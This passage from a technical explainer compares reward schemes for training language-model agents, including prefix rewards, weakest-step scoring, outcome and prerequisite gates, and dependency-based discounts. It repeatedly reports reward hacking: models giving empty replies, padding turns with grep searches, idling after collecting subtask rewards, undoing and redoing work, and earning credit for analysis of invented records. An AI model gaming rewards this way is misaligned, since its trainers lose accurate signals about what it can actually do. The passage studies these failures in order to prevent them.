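Liu and colleagues also proved that prefix rewards can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed for training. Their theorem treats a solution as a path through a tree with *H* steps. Each step offers two choices, only one path leads to the right answer, and the model starts by choosing at random. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, training needs at least about 2^*H*/*H* attempts if only the final answer is rewarded, and at most about *H* with prefix rewards. For 20 steps, these bounds are about 52,000 and 20 attempts.

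At the start, random attempts get all 20 choices right about once in a million tries, and a reward for the final answer gives no signal until that happens. With prefix rewards, half of the early attempts receive some reward for the first choice. Once the model reliably gets that choice right, about half of its attempts also get the second one right, and so on down the tree.

The gap is much smaller for a model that is already fairly reliable, because the final answer alone then provides a usable signal. The theorem also assumes that the trainer always locates the first error and that the model can't recover from a wrong choice.

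Another assumption behind prefix rewards is that every correct step leads toward the answer. But an agent can keep taking sensible preparatory steps without ever finishing. This may be why Chen and colleagues found that a prefix reward helped on one set of agent tasks but seriously hurt performance on two others.

### Scores that assume the earlier steps were right

A process reward model can avoid the ambiguity by answering a narrower question: if everything before this step is right, how likely is the step to go wrong? Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, call this Conditional Reward Modeling. They train a model to predict *h*ₜ, the probability that step *t* goes wrong given that all the steps before it are right. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that a solution with *T* steps is right throughout is

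*S* = (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*_T)

The reward for step *t* is log(1 − *h*ₜ). The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the rewards add up to log *S*. Here is the calculation for the first three steps of run D, with made-up probabilities:

| Step | *h* | 1 − *h* | Chance that everything so far is right | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the records | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
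| Clean them, counting refunds as sales | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.098 | −2.30 |
| Fit the forecast | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.093 | −0.05 |

Nearly all of the penalty falls on the cleaning mistake, and the competent forecast gets a reward close to zero. No reward is above zero, so adding steps can't raise the total.

A trained model might not score the forecast this way. It learns from failed solutions to identify the first wrong step and to give the whole solution a low chance of being right. The labels don't indicate whether the steps after that were competent.

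Zhang and colleagues derive their rewards from potential-based shaping, with the logarithm of the chance so far as the potential. But they don't set the potential back to zero at the end, so the shaping theorem's guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same doesn't apply. The total reward is the logarithm of the model's prediction, so a solution the model overrates gets too much reward.

The method still did well in training. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 48.5% on six mathematics benchmarks when trained on the new rewards alone, compared with 43.7% when trained on checked final answers and 36.9% with an ordinary process reward model. Combining the new rewards with checked answers raised the average to 49.7%. Some of these benchmarks are very small. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, of which the model solved 13 with the new rewards and 9 with checked answers.

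With the ordinary process reward model, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the solutions became long and repetitive.

### Scoring a solution by its weakest step

Adding up step scores rewards padding. Suppose a solution has three steps with scores of 0.8, −0.9 and 0.3, for a total of 0.2. If the model adds five harmless remarks that score 0.5 each, the total rises to 2.7, although the solution is still wrong. If the solution is scored by its lowest step instead, its score is −0.9 with or without the remarks.

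*Stop Summation* therefore scores a solution by its weakest step. Every step up to and including the weakest one gets that step's score as its return, and every later step gets 0. The software uses a smooth approximation of this rule. Under summing, a step's return is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Here are both methods applied to run D, with made-up step scores.

| Step in run D | Step score | Return when summing | Return by weakest step |
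|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the records | 0.9 | 2.4 | −0.8 |
| Clean them, counting refunds as sales | −0.8 | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| Fit the forecast | 0.7 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Write the report | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Update the software list | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

When step scores are summed, the cleaning mistake has a positive return because the later steps score well. The weakest-step rule corrects this, but it penalizes the successful fetch as heavily as the mistake. The paper's reasoning is that the earlier steps led the model to its worst step. VPPO would instead treat the fetch as part of the good prefix.

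With summing, training on mathematics problems collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, below the starting model's 39.5%. Training with the weakest-step rule reached 49.3% without checked final answers, compared with 48.3% for training on checked answers alone. On one benchmark, it matched the accuracy of training on checked answers in about 30% as many training steps.

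Combining the two methods, with checked answers for a tenth of the problems, gave 53.3%. Almost all of that last improvement came from one benchmark with 40 problems. With two other starting models, the combination beat the better single method by 2 to 3 points.

When answers weren't checked, the model eventually learned to exploit the weakest-step rule too. From about training step 270, it gave irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or no reply at all. The process reward model gave these replies high scores because it reads a solution from beginning to end and can't detect that nothing will follow a harmless opening. The replies also contained no real steps, so there was no weak step to lower the score. The rule therefore needs a separate reward for finishing the task.

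Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, use the same principle to train a process reward model without any step labels. Because they consider the correctness of a single step ill-defined after an error, their model estimates the probability *p*ₜ that the solution up to step *t* already contains an error. They combine these estimates into one prediction of whether the final answer is wrong:

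*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*_T*p*_T

Each weight *w*ₜ is proportional to exp(*p*ₜ/*α*), so higher estimates count for more. For example, if *α* = 1, estimates of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 give 0.75, between their average of 0.63 and maximum of 0.9.

Taking the maximum would express the principle more directly, but it failed in an early experiment. The last estimate covers the whole solution, so the model could predict the outcome from it alone, and the earlier estimates became meaningless. The weighted sum uses every estimate.

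Jia and colleagues tested the model on *ProcessBench* using the F1 score, here the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions. The larger version averaged 40.2, compared with 38.1 for the next-best method that needs no human step labels. It did worse than models trained on such labels, and the researchers did not use it as a training reward.

### Credit after a correction

Many models now check their work as they go and sometimes fix their mistakes. Suppose the agent in run D notices the refunds after fitting the forecast, cleans the records again and fits a new forecast. If everything after the first error counts as wrong, the repair counts as wrong too.

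Yang, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond the First Error* that existing process reward models are worse at judging solutions in which the writer makes a mistake and then corrects it. They tested three models on solutions that all ended with the right answer. The models accepted 98%, 79% and 93% of the solutions with no mistakes, but only 88%, 27% and 59% of those with a corrected mistake.

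They propose two rules for labeling the steps after an error:

- **Error propagation:** a step that builds on an earlier mistake, without correcting it or trying a new approach, is incorrect.
- **Error cessation:** a step that corrects the mistake, or starts a new approach without errors, is correct.

Under these rules, the first forecast in the repaired run is incorrect, while the second cleaning and the second forecast are correct.

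Yang and colleagues trained a process reward model with 7 billion parameters on 1.7 million examples that a language model had produced by applying the rules. When selecting from 64 solutions to each problem in a standard set, the reward model picked a correct one 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the best existing model. On a test of individual steps, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.828, compared with 0.768. The second test probably favors the new model, because judgments about steps after an error depend on which rules the labelers follow.

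Labels from sampled continuations can also wrongly credit a mistaken step when a continuation fixes it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to find continuations that explicitly correct the step, and counts them as failures for that step. With one model writing the continuations, this raised the labels' F1 score against human judgments from 0.52 to 0.69.

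Neither paper used its labels to train a model with reinforcement learning. If a trainer gave a fixed reward for every correct step, an agent could get more reward by making a mistake and repairing it than by getting the work right the first time. Potential-based shaping avoids this by subtracting as much reward for the mistake as it later adds for the repair. VPPO gives full reward to any solution that ends with the right answer, so it doesn't penalize a successful repair. But if the solution later goes wrong again, the repair falls in the penalized part.

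### Work that never depended on the error

The software list in the sales forecast raises a different problem, because nothing about it needs correcting. Suppose a prefix rule pays 0.2 for each subgoal the agent meets before the first failed one:

| Run | Additive partial credit | Prefix rule |
|---|---|---|
| A: everything succeeds | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B: invents the records | 0.8 | 0 |
| C: reports the failure | 0.2 | 0 |
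| D: honest cleaning mistake | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The prefix rule no longer gives credit for work on invented records, and it still gives run D credit for its fetch. But runs C and D get nothing for a correct software list, only because the agent updated it after another step had failed. If the agent had updated the list first, run C would get 0.2 and run D would get 0.4 for the same work. The rule also gives runs B and C the same reward, as the all-or-nothing rule does.

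A judge can avoid penalizing independent work by checking whether a step relies on the error. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instructs a language model to mark a paragraph as wrong if it relies on an earlier wrong one. A sound paragraph that doesn't rely on the error can still count as correct.

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, make the links between steps explicit. A language model lists the earlier steps that each step needs, which gives a dependency graph for the solution. It then checks each step against only those premises and assigns one of three labels:

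- A correct step is sound, and so are its premises.
- A native error is a mistake in the step itself.
- An accumulation error is a sound step with at least one faulty premise.

In run D, the cleaning is a native error, the forecast and the report are accumulation errors, and the fetch and the software list are correct. These labels record that the forecasting was competent even though its result was wrong, but the trainer still has to decide how much reward an accumulation error should get.

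Checking each step against its premises made error identification 6 to 16 percentage points more accurate on mathematics problems. The method depends on linking each step to the right premises, and Mukherjee and colleagues report that even openly available models found about 90% of these links. If the model missed the link between cleaning and forecasting in run D, it would label the forecast as correct.

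## Withholding credit until a prerequisite or the final result is met

The simplest rule for work that depends on a mistake is to give it no credit. A prerequisite gate does this by crediting a subgoal only if the agent has met its prerequisites. Researchers also use "gating" for a different rule, the outcome gate, which credits the steps only if the final result is good enough.

With a prerequisite gate, the reward is

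*R* = *w*₁*c*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ*u*ₙ

The weights *w*ᵢ and checks *c*ᵢ are the same as in additive partial credit. The new factor *u*ᵢ is 1 if the agent has truly met every subgoal upstream of *i*, and 0 otherwise. It is always 1 for a subgoal without prerequisites.

An outcome gate applies one factor to the whole rollout:

*R* = *z* × (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ)

Here *z* is 1 if the final result is good enough, and 0 if not. The four runs of the sales forecast score as follows:

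| Run | Additive partial credit | Prerequisite gate | Outcome gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: everything succeeds | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| B: invents the records | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C: reports the failure | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| D: honest cleaning mistake | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

Under the prerequisite gate, run B keeps only its credit for the software list, and run D keeps its credit for the list and the fetch. Unlike the prefix rule, the gate gives the same credit for the list no matter when the agent updates it. In a group of these four runs, the advantages are +1.68 for A, −0.15 for D, and −0.76 for both B and C. Training discourages run D only slightly, but it discourages the honest report as strongly as the invented records. If the login fails in every rollout, all of them earn 0.2, so the model learns nothing. That is better than additive credit, which would favor inventing the records, but it doesn't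 teach the model to report the failure.

The outcome gate gives the same scores as an all-or-nothing reward here, because the only run with a good result also met every subgoal. The scores differ when a rollout reaches a good result but misses a step. For example, if the trainer counts only the forecast as the final result, and an agent gets it right but omits the software list, the outcome gate gives 0.8 and the all-or-nothing reward gives 0.

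### Robots that must work in order

*STRUCTRL* (Yin, Woo and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated robots on household tasks and withholds credit for a subtask until its prerequisites are met. Before training, a language model splits each instruction into subtasks that the simulator can check and arranges them in stages. To pack a lunch, for example, the robot has to open a box, put in chicken and an apple in either order, and then close the box. It earns nothing for closing the box before the food is inside.

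A robot that completes subtask *i* after its prerequisites earns

0.6 / (1 + *T*ᵢ/*D*ᵢ)

where *T*ᵢ is the time since the last rewarded subtask and *D*ᵢ is the average time that the subtask took in demonstrations. A robot that matches the demonstrations earns 0.3, and one that takes three times as long earns 0.15. Completing the whole task earns another 2.0. Each subtask pays only once, so the robot can't collect more by opening the box again and again, as the bicycle agent did by riding in a loop.

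To see how much each part of the reward contributes, Yin and colleagues added the parts one at a time:

| Reward | Success on kitchen tasks (RoboCasa365) | Success on tabletop tasks (LIBERO-Long) |
|---|---|---|
| Final success only | 41.3% | 91.2% |
| Plus a fixed reward for each subtask | 47.4% | 94.7% |
| Plus higher rewards for faster work | 47.9% | 95.9% |
| Plus the prerequisite gate | 49.2% | 96.4% |

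Most of the gain came from giving any credit for subtasks. Withholding that credit until prerequisites were met added 1.3 points on the kitchen tasks. This is weak evidence that withholding helped, because repeated evaluations of the finished model had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The simulator probably already enforces much of the required order, since a robot can't put a bowl in the fridge without first picking it up. Withholding credit should matter more in office work, which has few such barriers.

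Arranging the subtasks in stages also has a drawback, because every subtask in an earlier stage becomes a prerequisite for every subtask in a later one. In the sales forecast task, updating the software list doesn't fit well in any stage. If it is in the first stage, the agent earns nothing for cleaning the records until it has updated the list. If it is in the last stage, run C earns nothing for updating the list. A full dependency graph avoids this problem by leaving the list update unconnected to the other subtasks.

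Even with a gate, the agent can prioritize the subtasks over the whole task. Yin and colleagues varied the number of rewarded checks on the kitchen tasks. Success peaked at 50.4% with an average of 5 checks per task and fell to 37.6% with 52, below the 40.2% for rewarding final success only. At the pace of the demonstrations, an agent earns a total of 1.5 from 5 checks, less than the 2.0 for finishing, but 4.2 from 14 checks. When the researchers capped that total in the 14-check version, success rose from 44.1% to 47.7%.

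The timing of the checks mattered too. Moving almost all the checks in the five-check version earlier in the same movement, such as partway through a grasp instead of at its end, lowered success from 50.4% to 47.4%. In some rollouts, robots collected the subtask rewards and then stood idle until time ran out.

The training method also affects how well a gate works. In the main experiments, which used PPO, success on the kitchen tasks was 49.1%. With GRPO, it was 44.9%. Yin and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because PPO can link each reward to the movement that earned it, while GRPO gives one advantage to the whole rollout.

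### Gates on an agent's plan

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to find and use unfamiliar software tools. The agent searches for tools, writes a plan that says which tools depend on which, and then calls them. One part of its reward scores each phase of tool calls:

phase score = *a* × (0.1 + 0.2*b* + 0.2*d* + 0.5*f*)

- *a* is 1 if the agent's searches really returned every tool in the plan, with no duplicates.
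- *b* is 1 if the plan lists all the required dependencies and no unsupported ones.
- *d* is 1 if the planned order respects the required dependencies.
- *f* is the share of planned tools that ran successfully after the tools they require had succeeded.

Suppose a plan has four tools and a valid order but omits one dependency from its list, and three of the four calls succeed. The phase scores 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.375 = 0.675. If the plan also names a tool that no search returned, *a* is 0, so the whole phase scores 0 regardless of how well the other calls went.

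The last factor, *f*, contains a second prerequisite gate. If one tool returns an account number that another tool needs, the agent gets credit for calling the second tool only if the first succeeded in an earlier turn. If the agent sends both calls at once, it gets no credit for the second because it can't yet have the number.

ParaAgent has an outcome gate as well. Yue and colleagues multiply the average phase score by the score for the final answer, limited to the range from 0 to 1. Without this gate, the agent's success rate on a set of tool-use tasks called ToolBench was 40.6%, compared with 49.7% for the full method. It was 44.6% when they removed the phase reward altogether, so on these tasks the ungated phase reward was worse than none. Yue and colleagues explain that a plan can be consistent and still leave out tools that the task needs. An agent that writes its own plan can thus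 earn a high phase score for a plan that doesn't solve the problem. (On a second benchmark with only 50 tasks, the ungated version solved one more task than the version without a phase reward, and two fewer than the full method.)

The gate doesn't separate honest answers from invented ones here either. A language model judges the answers and gives −0.5 both to an honest report that the tools failed and to an answer invented without enough evidence from the tools.

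### Step rewards that wait for the result

The most dramatic results for an outcome gate come from Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters to fix bugs in real software projects, with at most 15 turns per attempt. The final result earns one of four scores:

- −2 if the agent never submits its work
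- −1 if it submits without changing any code
- 0 if its changes fail the tests
- 10 if they pass

The agent can also earn up to 0.4 per turn: 0.1 for a well-formed action, 0.1 for a tool call that runs, and up to 0.2 depending on the tool. Without a gate, these small rewards can outweigh the final score. An agent that runs harmless commands for all 15 turns and never submits would get 6 − 2 = 4, while one that submits a failed fix on turn 5 would get only 2, because submitting ends the attempt.

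The ungated model learned a very similar behavior, repeatedly searching the files with the "grep" command until it ran out of turns. Its total reward kept rising during training while its score for the final result fell.

Sun and colleagues then withheld the step rewards when the final score was too low. Here are the results on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of bug fixing:

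| Training | Submitted | Submitted with changed code | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Ungated, 25 steps | 19.4% | 6.6% | 0.0% |
| Ungated, 100 steps | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Gated, 25 steps | 67.0% | 23.8% | 0.2% |
| Gated, 75 steps | 93.8% | 22.4% | 0.2% |
| Gated, 100 steps | 80.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |

The gate prevented the collapse, but the model didn't get any better at fixing bugs. It solved 0.2% of the problems before training and at every later checkpoint. On a second set of 50 bugs in Linux, the submission rate rose from 22% to 86%, but the model still solved none.

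Most of the additional submissions were also empty. The model submitted without changing any code in 28% of attempts before training and in 71% at step 75. The final-result scores alone encourage this, since an empty submission gets −1 and no submission gets −2. The high submission rate is therefore poor evidence that the gated step rewards taught the model anything useful about programming.

The paper is also unclear about when the gate opens. The threshold is 0, which is also the score for changes that fail the tests. In the formula, the gate stays closed when the score is less than or equal to the threshold, so only a solved problem would earn step rewards. But the accompanying definition counts a score equal to the threshold as positive, and the text describes withholding step rewards only when the agent submits nothing or makes no changes. A model that solves one problem in 500 would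 almost never receive step rewards under the formula, whereas under the text any change to the code, however useless, would make it eligible for them.

An experiment with other thresholds suggests that the software followed the paper's text rather than its formula. Sun and colleagues describe a threshold of 10 as withholding step rewards unless the agent solves the problem. Under the formula, this threshold would withhold them even then, because 10 is the highest possible score. The rates of submitting and changing code improved more slowly with a threshold of 10 than with −1, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign that step rewards can help. With a threshold of −2, which they describe as no gate, both rates fell to zero after 75 steps.

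### An outcome gate that opens often

An outcome gate is more useful when the model already succeeds fairly often. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to judge which of two long answers is better, using searches of Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature. The model earns 1 for a correct verdict, plus 0.5 if it also chose the right search tool, but earns 0 for a wrong verdict whichever tool it chose.

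They compared this with two simpler rewards. When only the verdict earned credit, the model gave shorter responses, avoided the search tools and judged less accurately. When using the right tool earned credit even after a wrong verdict, the model searched excessively in both training and later tests. The gate avoided both problems. Doubling the reward for tools made no statistically significant difference.

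A model that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so this gate opens often even at the start of training. Hu and colleagues used groups of five rollouts, and only about 3% of those groups would contain no correct guess. The gate also helps when every verdict in a group is correct. A reward for the verdict alone would then give all five rollouts the same score and no advantage, while the gated reward still gives higher scores to the rollouts that used the right tool.

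*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), an account of training runs that went wrong, describes a search agent whose reward held steady at 0.50 while its share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma recommends making the reward depend on correctness when a model learns to exploit a reward with several parts. When the reward is above zero but the model solves no more problems than before, Verma first checks whether the model can do the task at all. That is the right check for Sun and colleagues' model, and gating the step rewards would not change whether that model can do the task.

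### The costs of a closed gate

An outcome gate is as sparse as an all-or-nothing reward, so on long tasks most groups can end up with only zero rewards. Lowering the threshold opens the gate more often but also lets the agent earn step rewards for worse results.

Failed rollouts can still earn credit under a prerequisite gate, but how much they earn depends heavily on the earliest checks. Suppose the agent fetches the sales records in only 1% of rollouts. About 85% of groups of sixteen rollouts then contain no successful fetch, so no rollout in those groups earns credit for cleaning, forecasting or reporting. The agent can hardly learn the later steps until it has learned the first one. The restarts described earlier avoid this problem.

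Gates also increase the effect of verifier mistakes on the reward. If the verifier wrongly rejects the fetch in run A, additive credit falls from 1.0 to 0.8. With a prerequisite gate, credit falls to 0.2, the same as for run B, because the three correct steps downstream also lose their credit. If the verifier instead accepts run B's invented records as real, the gated credit for that run rises from 0.2 to 1.0.

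Small error rates compound when credit depends on several checks passing. If each of the five checks independently rejects correct work 10% of the time, a perfect run earns an average of 0.90 with additive credit, 0.80 with a prerequisite gate, and 0.59 with an all-or-nothing reward that requires every check to pass.

Error rates of this size are realistic when a language model does the checking. ParaAgent's judge assesses whether each answer is complete, whether it is faithful to the tool results, and whether those results were sufficient. On 100 examples labeled by people, its verdicts matched the labels 89%, 83% and 81% of the time, respectively. All three therefore matched on at most 81% of the answers, or about 60% if the disagreements were independent. Not every disagreement changes the reward, but some cause the outcome gate to withhold credit from good work or allow it for bad work.

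The dependency graph can be wrong too. Yue and colleagues had language models vote on the links between about 50,000 tools, which produced 43,087 required dependencies. A missing link lets the agent earn credit for work that depends on a failed step, and a false link withholds credit from independent work. If the graph for the sales forecast wrongly included a link from the fetch to the software list, run C would get no credit for a correct list. A trainer who is unsure about the links or the checks can reduce the credit for downstream work instead of removing it.

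## Discounting credit along the dependency graph

Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping (DARS) reduces the credit for work that depends on a mistake but doesn't remove that credit entirely. Chen and colleagues, who gave the example of the agent that picks body wash instead of lotion, published the method in October 2026. The discount keeps some of the learning signal that a prerequisite gate removes, but it also still partly rewards work on invented records.

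### How the discount works

Each type of task has a fixed pattern of dependencies. In ALFWorld's household tasks, the agent has to locate an object, pick it up, heat, cool or clean it if the task requires it, and put it in the right place. These subgoals form a chain, and a task with two objects has two separate chains. WebShop's graphs follow the pattern of the lotion example.

When a rollout ends, a language model called the annotator reads all of it and lists the subgoals of that particular task. For every step, it reports three kinds of events:

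- A verify event means that the step met a subgoal.
- An invalidate event means that the step broke a subgoal.
- A repair event means that the step corrected an earlier break.

A repair alone doesn't count as meeting the subgoal, so the agent has to meet it again, in the same step or later. The annotator gives no scores, and ordinary code calculates the reward from the events.

Let *c*ᵢ be 1 if the agent has met subgoal *i* and not broken it since, and 0 otherwise. If something upstream of the subgoal is broken, *d*ᵢ is the number of arrows from the nearest broken prerequisite. The discount is then

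*v*ᵢ = exp(−λ*d*ᵢ)

and *v*ᵢ is 1 if nothing upstream is broken. The setting λ controls the strength of the discount. With λ = 0 there is none. With λ = 1, the default, a subgoal directly below a broken prerequisite keeps 37% of its credit, the next one down keeps 14%, and the one after that 5%. An infinite λ gives a hard gate below every broken prerequisite.

The potential is the average discounted credit over all *n* subgoals:

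Φ = (*c*₁*v*₁ + *c*₂*v*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*v*ₙ) / *n*

Each step earns the change in Φ that it causes. Most of the experiments clip this reward to between −0.3 and +0.3.

DARS keeps the reward for the final result. On agent tasks, Chen and colleagues combine it with GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization), a group-relative training method that gives every action two advantages. The first reflects the final result of the whole rollout. The second compares actions that different rollouts took from the same state, and only the second advantage uses the DARS rewards.

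### The shopping example

Suppose the agent has chosen a lotion that meets all four requirements. It then picks body wash by mistake, and later goes back to the lotion. With λ = 1 and no clipping, the credit changes as follows:

| What the agent does | Type | Size | Scent | Price | Potential | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the right lotion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | |
| Picks body wash | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.43 | −0.57 |
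| Goes back to the lotion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.57 |

The mistake removes more than the product type's quarter of the credit, because size and scent also lose most of theirs. Price keeps its full credit. Going back to the lotion meets the product type requirement again and restores full credit for size and scent without further work, so the detour as a whole earns nothing.

Chen and colleagues recorded a similar detour during training. An agent opened the page of a suitable bathroom light, left it, searched again, returned to the same page and bought the light. Leaving the page lowered the potential from 1 to 0.5, and returning restored it. After clipping, these two steps earned −0.3 and +0.3. A reward for the final purchase alone would not have distinguished between the two steps.

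Clipping can upset this balance. In a chain of three completed subgoals, breaking the first one lowers the potential by 0.83, but clipping limits the agent's loss to 0.3. If the agent then repairs the subgoal in one step and meets it again in another, the potential rises by 0.50 and 0.33, and each step earns 0.3. The agent gains 0.3 overall by undoing and redoing its own work. Chen and colleagues looked for this behavior in 57,600 rollouts from three ALFWorld training runs. A break followed by a repair occurred in only 1.2–1.5% of the rollouts, and the share did not keep rising during training.

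### What run B still earns

Here are the final potentials for the sales forecast, assuming that the annotator marks the fetch as broken in run B and the cleaning as broken in run D:

| Run | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: everything succeeds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B: invents the records | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| C: reports the failure | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
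| D: honest cleaning mistake | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

At the default setting, run B scores 0.31 and run C scores 0.20, even though the annotator caught the failed fetch. The extra 0.11 is credit for cleaning, forecasting and reporting on records that don't exist. Run B scores higher than run C at every finite λ.

The reward for the final result can't correct this, because both runs fail. A stronger discount may not help much either. Chen and colleagues use the version of GiGPO that divides by the standard deviation, so when only one rollout like B and one like C are compared, a smaller gap between their rewards produces the same advantages.

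Potential-based shaping would cancel the credit by setting the potential to zero at the end, but the standard form of DARS does not. Chen and colleagues do not claim that their rewards preserve the best policy. In one set of WebShop experiments, they did cancel the credit at the last turn, so that the shaping added nothing to a rollout's discounted total. With that change, runs B and C would receive the same total.

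### Prerequisites that the agent never met

The formula discounts work only downstream of a *broken* prerequisite. If the agent never met a prerequisite but the annotator recorded no error, the work that depends on it keeps full credit. So if the annotator marks the failed fetch in run B as not done, the run earns 0.80 at every λ, including an infinite one.

Whether this happens depends on the annotator's instructions, which differ between tasks:

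- For household tasks, the instructions tell the annotator to mark an error when the agent takes an unheated object although the task asks for a hot one. In practice, the annotator checks only that it is the right kind of object. In all 117 sampled rollouts where the agent did heat, cool or clean the object as required, the annotator had accepted the pickup by then. A skipped heating step may therefore count as merely not done.
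- For questions that require searching, a search that finds nothing relevant is not an error. The missing fact stays unestablished, and a later fact can still earn full credit. The final answer counts only if the retrieved evidence supports it.
- For mathematics without tools, an "unjustified leap" is an error.

None of the instructions has a general rule for skipped prerequisites. A failed login resembles a search that finds nothing, so an annotator following the search instructions might well leave it unmarked. The requirement that evidence support the final answer would then lead the annotator to mark run B's report, but not its cleaning or forecast.

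A trainer can close this gap by discounting below every prerequisite that isn't met. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, do this with a method called GEAR, which scores written answers against a list of criteria. A judge gives criterion *i* a score *p*ᵢ between 0 and 1. If the criterion has one prerequisite *j*, its credited score is

*q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ × (*q*ⱼ + (1 − *q*ⱼ) × *r*)

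where *r* is the share of credit that survives when the prerequisite fails. It is 0.6 for a weak dependency and 0.2 for a strong one. It is 0 for a criterion that applies only in certain circumstances, such as a penalty for leaving out a warning when the answer gives medical advice. For several prerequisites, the method multiplies the factors.

With *r* = 0.2, run B gets 0 for the fetch, 0.2 for the cleaning, 0.36 for the forecast and 0.49 for the report. Its total is 0.41, about twice run C's. Credit rises with distance from the failure, the opposite of what happens under DARS, because the partly credited cleaning counts as a partly met prerequisite for the forecast. Adding arrows from the fetch directly to the forecast and the report would lower the total to 0.26.

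Lv and colleagues compared GEAR with a plain sum and with a hard gate on medical, legal and general writing tasks, using three training runs for each method:

| Model | Plain sum | Hard gate | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The hard gate did worse than ignoring the dependencies. When human annotators judged the prerequisite to be met, the gate should have left the downstream credit alone, but it kept only 23% of it, compared with 65% for GEAR. The result is therefore evidence against gating on a noisy judge's scores, and weaker evidence against gating on reliable checks. Lv and colleagues also tried writing the prerequisites into the text of each criterion and using a plain sum, which is much simpler and gave about half of GEAR's improvement.

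### Results on agent tasks

The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed, or of questions they answered correctly, after training with GiGPO alone and with GiGPO plus DARS. Search-R1 is a question-answering task in which the agent searches Wikipedia.

| Task | Model size | GiGPO | DARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.5 billion parameters | 86.9% | 96.9% |
| ALFWorld | 7 billion | 98.1% | 98.6% |
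| WebShop, extra training for both | 7 billion | 86.8% | 88.3% |
| Search-R1, unseen questions | 7 billion | 39.5% | 41.6% |

DARS leads GiGPO by ten points on ALFWorld partly because GiGPO declined late in its run. At training step 200, GiGPO scored 90.2% and DARS 91.0%. GiGPO then got worse, while DARS eventually improved. Each result comes from a single training run, and the margins of error Chen and colleagues report cover only repeated tests of the finished model, so another pair of runs might give a very different gap.

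On WebShop, DARS mostly seems to speed up learning. In two runs with the smaller model, DARS led GiGPO by 5 points after 150 steps, but GiGPO had caught up by step 200. Chen and colleagues also continued training a small model that GiGPO had already trained, and another 400 steps of GiGPO helped it as much as 400 steps of DARS. The larger model, when trained from the start with DARS, met more of the shoppers' requirements on average than with GiGPO (a score of 87.9 against 85.7) but did not complete more purchases correctly (76.2% against 77.3%).

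The gains in mathematics without tools were small. A model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 57.5% before training, 58.2% after training with DARS, and 56.9% after training with a single reward for the whole solution based on the same annotations.

### How strong the discount should be

Chen and colleagues trained the small ALFWorld model with four values of λ, for 150 steps each:

| λ | Tasks completed |
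|---|---|
| 0 (no discount) | 90.2% |
| 0.5 | 94.3% |
| 1 | 91.4% |
| Infinite (no credit below a break) | 84.2% |

A moderate discount did best, and removing the credit entirely did worst. A discount also did better in longer comparisons. With λ = 1, the small model reached 92.0% and the larger one 98.6%. Without the discount, they reached 86.0% and 95.2%. These scores were below those of GiGPO alone in comparable runs (88.7% and 98.1%), so undiscounted subgoal credit may have hurt performance overall.

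An infinite λ may have done poorly because work after a mistake still contains something worth learning, or because it does more damage than a soft discount when an annotation is wrong. If the annotator wrongly marks run A's fetch as broken, run A gets the same step credit as run B in the earlier table. Lowering the reward for invented records therefore also lowers the reward for good work that the annotator misjudges. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Agents in ALFWorld also can't invent objects, so the sweep can't measure the harm from rewarding run B.

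The shape of the graph mattered more than the strength of the discount. Chen and colleagues replaced WebShop's graph with a single chain in the order of the agent's steps, so that an error reduced the credit for every later step. Success fell from 63.2% to 49.0%. In the sales forecast, a chain like this would make the software list depend on the report.

An earlier version of the reward had no graph and gave credit for the steps before the first error. Compared with GiGPO, it raised success on ALFWorld by 3.2 points, because household tasks are mostly chains. On WebShop, it lowered the average task score by 42 points, because the agent could get credit for sensible browsing without buying anything. On Search-R1, success fell to zero, and 96% of rollouts ended without an answer.

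### Searching without answering

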